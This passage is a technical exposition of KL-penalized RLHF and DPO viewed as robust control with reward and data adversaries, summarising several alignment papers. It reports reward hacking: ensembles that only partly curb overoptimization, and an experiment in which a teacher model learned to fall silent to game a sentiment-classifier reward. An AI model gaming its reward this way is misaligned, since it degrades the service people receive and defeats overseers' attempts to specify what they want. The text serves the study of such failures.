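When the soft optimizer acted alone, the reward adversary cut the risky action's reward by 0.380. In the combined problem, it raises the value of the risky action by 0.176 and cuts that of the safe one by 0.149, because the agent now takes the safe action more often than π0 does. The adversary that biases the coin still lowers the value of the risky action, so the two adversaries have opposite effects on it. Adding doubt about the coin to the soft optimizer lowers the probability of the risky action from 0.731 to 0.42, whereas adding a KL penalty on the policy to the multiplier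 agent raises that probability from zero to 0.42. A designer who added the penalty to make the multiplier agent more robust to a biased coin would therefore make it less robust.

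## Language-model fine-tuning: what the KL penalty covers and what it leaves out

Developers of chat models use the soft optimizer's objective to fine-tune them on human feedback. They show people a prompt x with two responses and ask which is better. From these comparisons they fit a reward model r(x,a), which scores response a to prompt x, by assuming that a person prefers a to b with probability

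σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model π to maximize

E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) r(x,a) − (1/β) KL(π(·|x)||π0(·|x)) ],

where the reference policy π0 is the model before this stage. (Many papers on fine-tuning write β for the coefficient of the KL term, which is 1/β here.)

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the transitions are certain and a belief adversary has nothing to distort. The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is the expected sum of their divergences at each token, so we can treat a response as a single choice from a very large set of actions.

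*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the KL-penalized objective without an adversary. The best policy is proportional to π0(a|x) exp(βr(x,a)), which is a Bayesian posterior if we treat the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

### What remains uncertain in a single reply

A designer can still be wrong about the reward model, the mix of prompts users will send, and how well the people who made the comparisons represent the users.

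For each prompt x, the KL penalty's reward adversary can choose any Δr with E_π0[exp(βΔr(x,·))] ≤ 1, but it cannot make some prompts more common. Suppose the objective is 1.62 on easy prompts and 0.5 on hard ones. If 90% of training prompts are easy, the average in training is 1.51, but if only half of users' prompts are easy, their average is 1.06. A heavier KL penalty does not protect against this change in the mix. If the model could learn a separate policy for every prompt, the mix would not affect which policy is best, because each prompt's objective could be maximized independently. In practice the mix matters because one network has to serve all prompts, and because trainers have less data on rare ones.

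A change in the people alters the reward, but the reward adversary is a poor guide to the size of that change. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so we can add any constant to all the rewards for a prompt. Suppose we choose the constants so that the reference policy π0 has a mean reward of zero under both the learned and the true reward. Any reward error then averages zero under π0, and by Jensen's inequality the average of its exponential exceeds 1 unless the error is zero. No nonzero error therefore satisfies the adversary's constraint, so a guarantee of improvement over the reference policy always needs the correction term c from the earlier bound.

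For example, suppose 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B, but only 40% of users do. The learned rewards are 0.549 for A and −0.549 for B, and the true rewards are −0.203 and 0.203. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model π0, the soft policy chooses A 75% of the time. Relative to π0, it gains 0.275 under the learned rewards but loses 0.101 under the true ones. The corrected bound allows a loss of up to 0.116. The adversary's constraint depends only on β and π0, so it doesn't change with the number of annotators.

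### Reward adversaries tied to the comparisons

One alternative is to let the preference data determine which reward errors the adversary may use. In a pessimistic ensemble, trainers fit several reward models to the data and give each response the lowest of their scores. This is a maxmin rule over a short list of rewards. It discourages responses on which the models disagree, but if every model overrates the same response, the lowest score is also too high. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help against overoptimization, the loss of true quality as a model is optimized for a learned reward. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

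Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, instead let the adversary choose any reward function in a large class, at a price. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied correlated proxies.) For a policy π, the adversary minimizes

η ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] ) + L(r),

where L(r) is the average loss of reward r on the comparisons and "base" is a policy that the data cover well, such as the responses that people preferred. The adversary wants π to look bad relative to the baseline, but a reward that contradicts the data has a high L(r). In their experiments η is 0.005, so reducing the policy's advantage by 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the average loss by less than 0.005.

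The agent maximizes the adversary's minimum, with the usual KL penalty included. If the reward class is suitably convex, the adversary can move first without changing the solution. For a given reward, the agent's best reply is the soft policy π_r, which satisfies

r(x,a) = V(x) + (1/β) log( π_r(a|x)/π0(a|x) ).

The last term is the familiar worst-case perturbation of the KL penalty's reward adversary. Substituting this formula removes the reward model from the problem, and the adversary's objective becomes

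(η/β) E_base[ −log π_r(a|x) ] + L( (1/β) log(π_r/π0) ).

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses, and the second is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The supervised loss that some trainers already added to DPO therefore represents a reward adversary.

Their small example shows why DPO needs the added supervised loss. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model chooses them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for these two responses, so any policy that sometimes gives the first and never gives the second minimizes the loss. One such policy splits evenly between the first and third responses and earns 0.5, less than the reference model's 0.675. Adding the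 supervised loss moves all the probability to the first response.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged 150 comparisons with DPO for each model, and the method won 56% and 54% of them. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so neither result rules out a tie. Both models' scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, also rose slightly, from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses, and the method prevented much of that fall, although this is weaker evidence because the supervised loss raises that probability directly.

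Their theory also applies to new prompts, but it assumes coverage instead of an adversary. If no prompt is more than ten times as common among users as in training, the bound on the policy's shortfall is at most ten times as large as it is for the training prompts.

### Adversaries that change the preference data

More recent methods put the adversary on the data distribution. They choose a policy to minimize its worst expected loss over distributions P near the training distribution:

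min over π of max over P of E_P[loss].

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a direct analogue of robust control, with shifted preference data in place of shifted transition laws. The method is closer to Hansen and Sargent's than the policy penalty is, because the adversary changes probabilities. However, these are the probabilities of prompts, responses and human judgments in a dataset, not of what happens after the model acts.

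Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this to the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and preferences. In their KL version, the adversary may choose any distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the data. Its best choice gives comparison i a weight proportional to

exp( loss_i / τ ),

which is the exponential tilt of the belief adversary with τ in place of θ. The practical algorithm fixes τ instead of the size of the KL ball, so it resembles multiplier preferences more than constraint preferences.

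For their largest model, Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.005 or 0.01. At 0.01, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few comparisons can dominate the worst case. Economists judge whether θ is reasonable by how easily the worst case can be distinguished from the data, and one this concentrated would be easy to distinguish from the training data.

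In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated as the preferences shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the training preferences and then deteriorated, while the robust versions stayed stable. In another experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned and tested on general benchmarks. The robust version with τ = 0.01 scored 0.75 on following explicit instructions, compared with 0.62 for DPO, and 0.22 on mathematics, compared with 0.03. It did worse on multistep reasoning, scoring 0.36 against DPO's 0.44.

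Some of that advantage may come from a weak baseline. Plain DPO scored 75.4% on instructions and 19.5% on mathematics in *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), which fine-tuned the same model with preferences from the same reward model but used a different training pipeline. Also, these benchmarks measure ability, so they provide little evidence about whether a model suits people with different preferences.

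According to the known bounds, the robust methods need more data than DPO. With n comparisons, the bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4) for the robust methods and like n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for DPO.

A KL adversary can only reweight comparisons that are in the data, so it can't represent a group if no one from that group took part. Xu and colleagues' other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between examples. Its adversary can therefore also shift probability to examples near those in the data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the shifts a method protects against depend on the kind of ambiguity set as well as its size, and that the distance used may not match how people judge similarity.

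### When doubt about people acts like a heavier penalty

Other methods account for uncertainty in only one part of the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers shifts in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the prompts and responses as reliable and lets the adversary change only the probability that people prefer one response to another. It argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but is unlikely to resolve the noise in human preferences.

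We can work out what such an adversary does if it pays τ per unit of KL divergence, separately for each pair of responses. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer A to B, and let m be the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for A and B. The adversary's tilt changes the log odds from log(p/(1 − p)) to log(p/(1 − p)) − m/τ. The best m equals these new log odds, so

m = ( τ/(1 + τ) ) log( p/(1 − p) ).

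Every reward difference shrinks by the same factor. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy is flexible enough, the result is exactly the soft policy with β replaced by βτ/(1 + τ). With p = 0.75, β = 1 and τ = 1, the policy chooses A 63.4% of the time instead of 75%. If only 40% of users prefer A, the policy's loss relative to the reference model falls from 0.101 to 0.054.

In this special case, ambiguity about probabilities leads to the same behaviour as a heavier KL penalty on the policy. The probabilities describe how people answer comparisons, so the equivalence does not protect against a wrong model of an action's effects. The equivalence also fails if the adversary can trade distortions across pairs, because the adversary then concentrates them on the comparisons with the highest losses.

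Most datasets record one definite preference per pair, so p is 1 and a KL adversary cannot change it. Jian and Yang avoid this problem by allowing the adversary to reverse a preference with probability up to ρ. Reversing it raises the DPO loss by m, so for positive m the robust loss is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρm.

Plain DPO would increase m without limit. For ρ below one half, the robust loss has its minimum at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 for ρ = 0.05. At β = 1, training raises the odds of the preferred response over the other by at most a factor of 19 relative to the reference model.

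The full method has two more adversaries. One changes the proportions of different groups of data, within a limit on the total change. The other moves each prompt's numerical representation, with a penalty proportional to the square of the distance. The policy minimizes the loss under the worst combination of the three.

They tested it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on text labelled by emotion. They divided the data into six groups, then changed the group proportions, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, or changed the reward behind the preferences. The table shows the percentage of test preferences that each method predicted correctly in the group where it did worst.

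| Method | Changed proportions | Reworded prompts | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
| Group adversary only | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Prompt adversary only | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| Preference adversary only | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| All three adversaries | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 |

The combined method did best in two columns, but the adversary designed for a given shift was not always the most useful against it. The prompt adversary alone helped more than the group adversary when group proportions changed, and more than the preference adversary when preferences changed. The prompt adversary may work partly as a general regularizer. The benefit of the Wasserstein method also depends on the model, since with LLaMA-3.2-1B it did worse than DPO on nine of ten measures.

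### Tool replies and the KL term

A model that searches the web or runs code gets replies that it did not write, and these can vary even when it makes the same call. Here there is a transition model to get wrong. Let h_t be the transcript before the agent's action a_t, and let o_t be the reply. The log ratio of a transcript's probability under π to its probability under π0 is

Σ_t log( π(a_t|h_t) P(o_t|h_t,a_t) / ( π0(a_t|h_t) P(o_t|h_t,a_t) ) ) = Σ_t log( π(a_t|h_t)/π0(a_t|h_t) ).

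The environment's probabilities cancel, so the KL divergence between the policies contains no term for tool tokens. The tool's replies affect the divergence only by determining which situations the agent faces.

A language model also assigns probabilities to tool tokens, so an implementation could include them in the training objective by mistake. Including them in the KL term would penalize changes to the model's predictions of tool output, keeping those predictions close to the reference model's even where both were wrong. Including them in the reward-weighted loss would make the model more likely to predict tool outputs that happened to come with high rewards. Control as inference produces the same optimism when it assumes good luck. Trainers should leave tool tokens out of both terms.

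Leaving the tool's replies out of the KL penalty makes the calculation correct but adds no robustness to changes in the tool. Suppose the safe action in the running example is to answer from memory, and the risky one is to call a tool that works half the time. At β = 1 the agent calls the tool with probability 0.731. If the tool works only one time in five after deployment, the agent's expected reward is 0.854, compared with 0.9 under the reference policy and 1 if it never called the tool. To guard against this, trainers would need a second adversary that acts on the replies. They could sample several replies to the same call and give more weight to the bad ones, as the belief adversary does with the coin.

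### Can the reference model be trusted?

The reward adversary's constraint assumes that π0 is trustworthy. But in fine-tuning, π0 is a learned model that imitates people, and it may give some probability to behaviour that those people would always avoid. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies how an optimizer can use that probability.

An agent can have a small KL divergence from an imitator and still have a large one from the person being imitated, even when the person's divergence from the imitator is small. Suppose the person never takes some harmful action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches the person, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's is about 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite because the agent sometimes takes an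 action the person never takes.

Better imitation does not necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives weight to every computable model of the person, with each extra bit of program length halving a model's prior weight. Each model has a modified version that behaves the same until some new kind of event happens, and then pursues high reward. If the modification takes Δ extra bits of code, the modified models together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. Data from before the event cannot reduce this share, because the modified and original models predict those data equally well. From the event onwards, the reward-seeking policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ log 2, however long the agent acts. For Δ = 20, this bound is 13.9.

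More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these events become rarer extremely slowly. Their theorem is about an idealized imitator that no one can build, but the mechanism it describes is easy to test.

In the experiment, a language model played a teacher, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the teacher first fell silent. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence.

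A budget of 10 allows the agent to adopt behaviour that the reference model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore a student. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the trained agent's in 85% of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger one. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. A small penalty per token can therefore mislead, and Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total.

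This also weakens the protection against reward errors. The reward adversary can cut rewards further for responses that π0 gives less often. If the people would never give that response, using a perfect copy of them as π0 would let the adversary cut its reward without limit. A learned reference that gives the response a probability of one in 22,000 limits the cut to 10 at β = 1, and a flawed reward model may overrate the response by more than that.

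Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of a set of plausible models of the person. This applies a maxmin rule to uncertainty about the reference policy. If two models give an action probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001, an evenly weighted average gives about 0.05, while the cautious reference gives 0.0001. At β = 1, this raises the largest possible reward cut for that action from 3.0 to 9.2. If the set contains the true model of the person, the agent diverges at least as much from the cautious reference as from the person, so a limit on the first divergence also limits the second.

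The lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. In theory, these requests become rare over time. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute the cautious reference, so they could not test it. They were reluctant to recommend a small ensemble as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible, since the ensemble might omit the model that matters.
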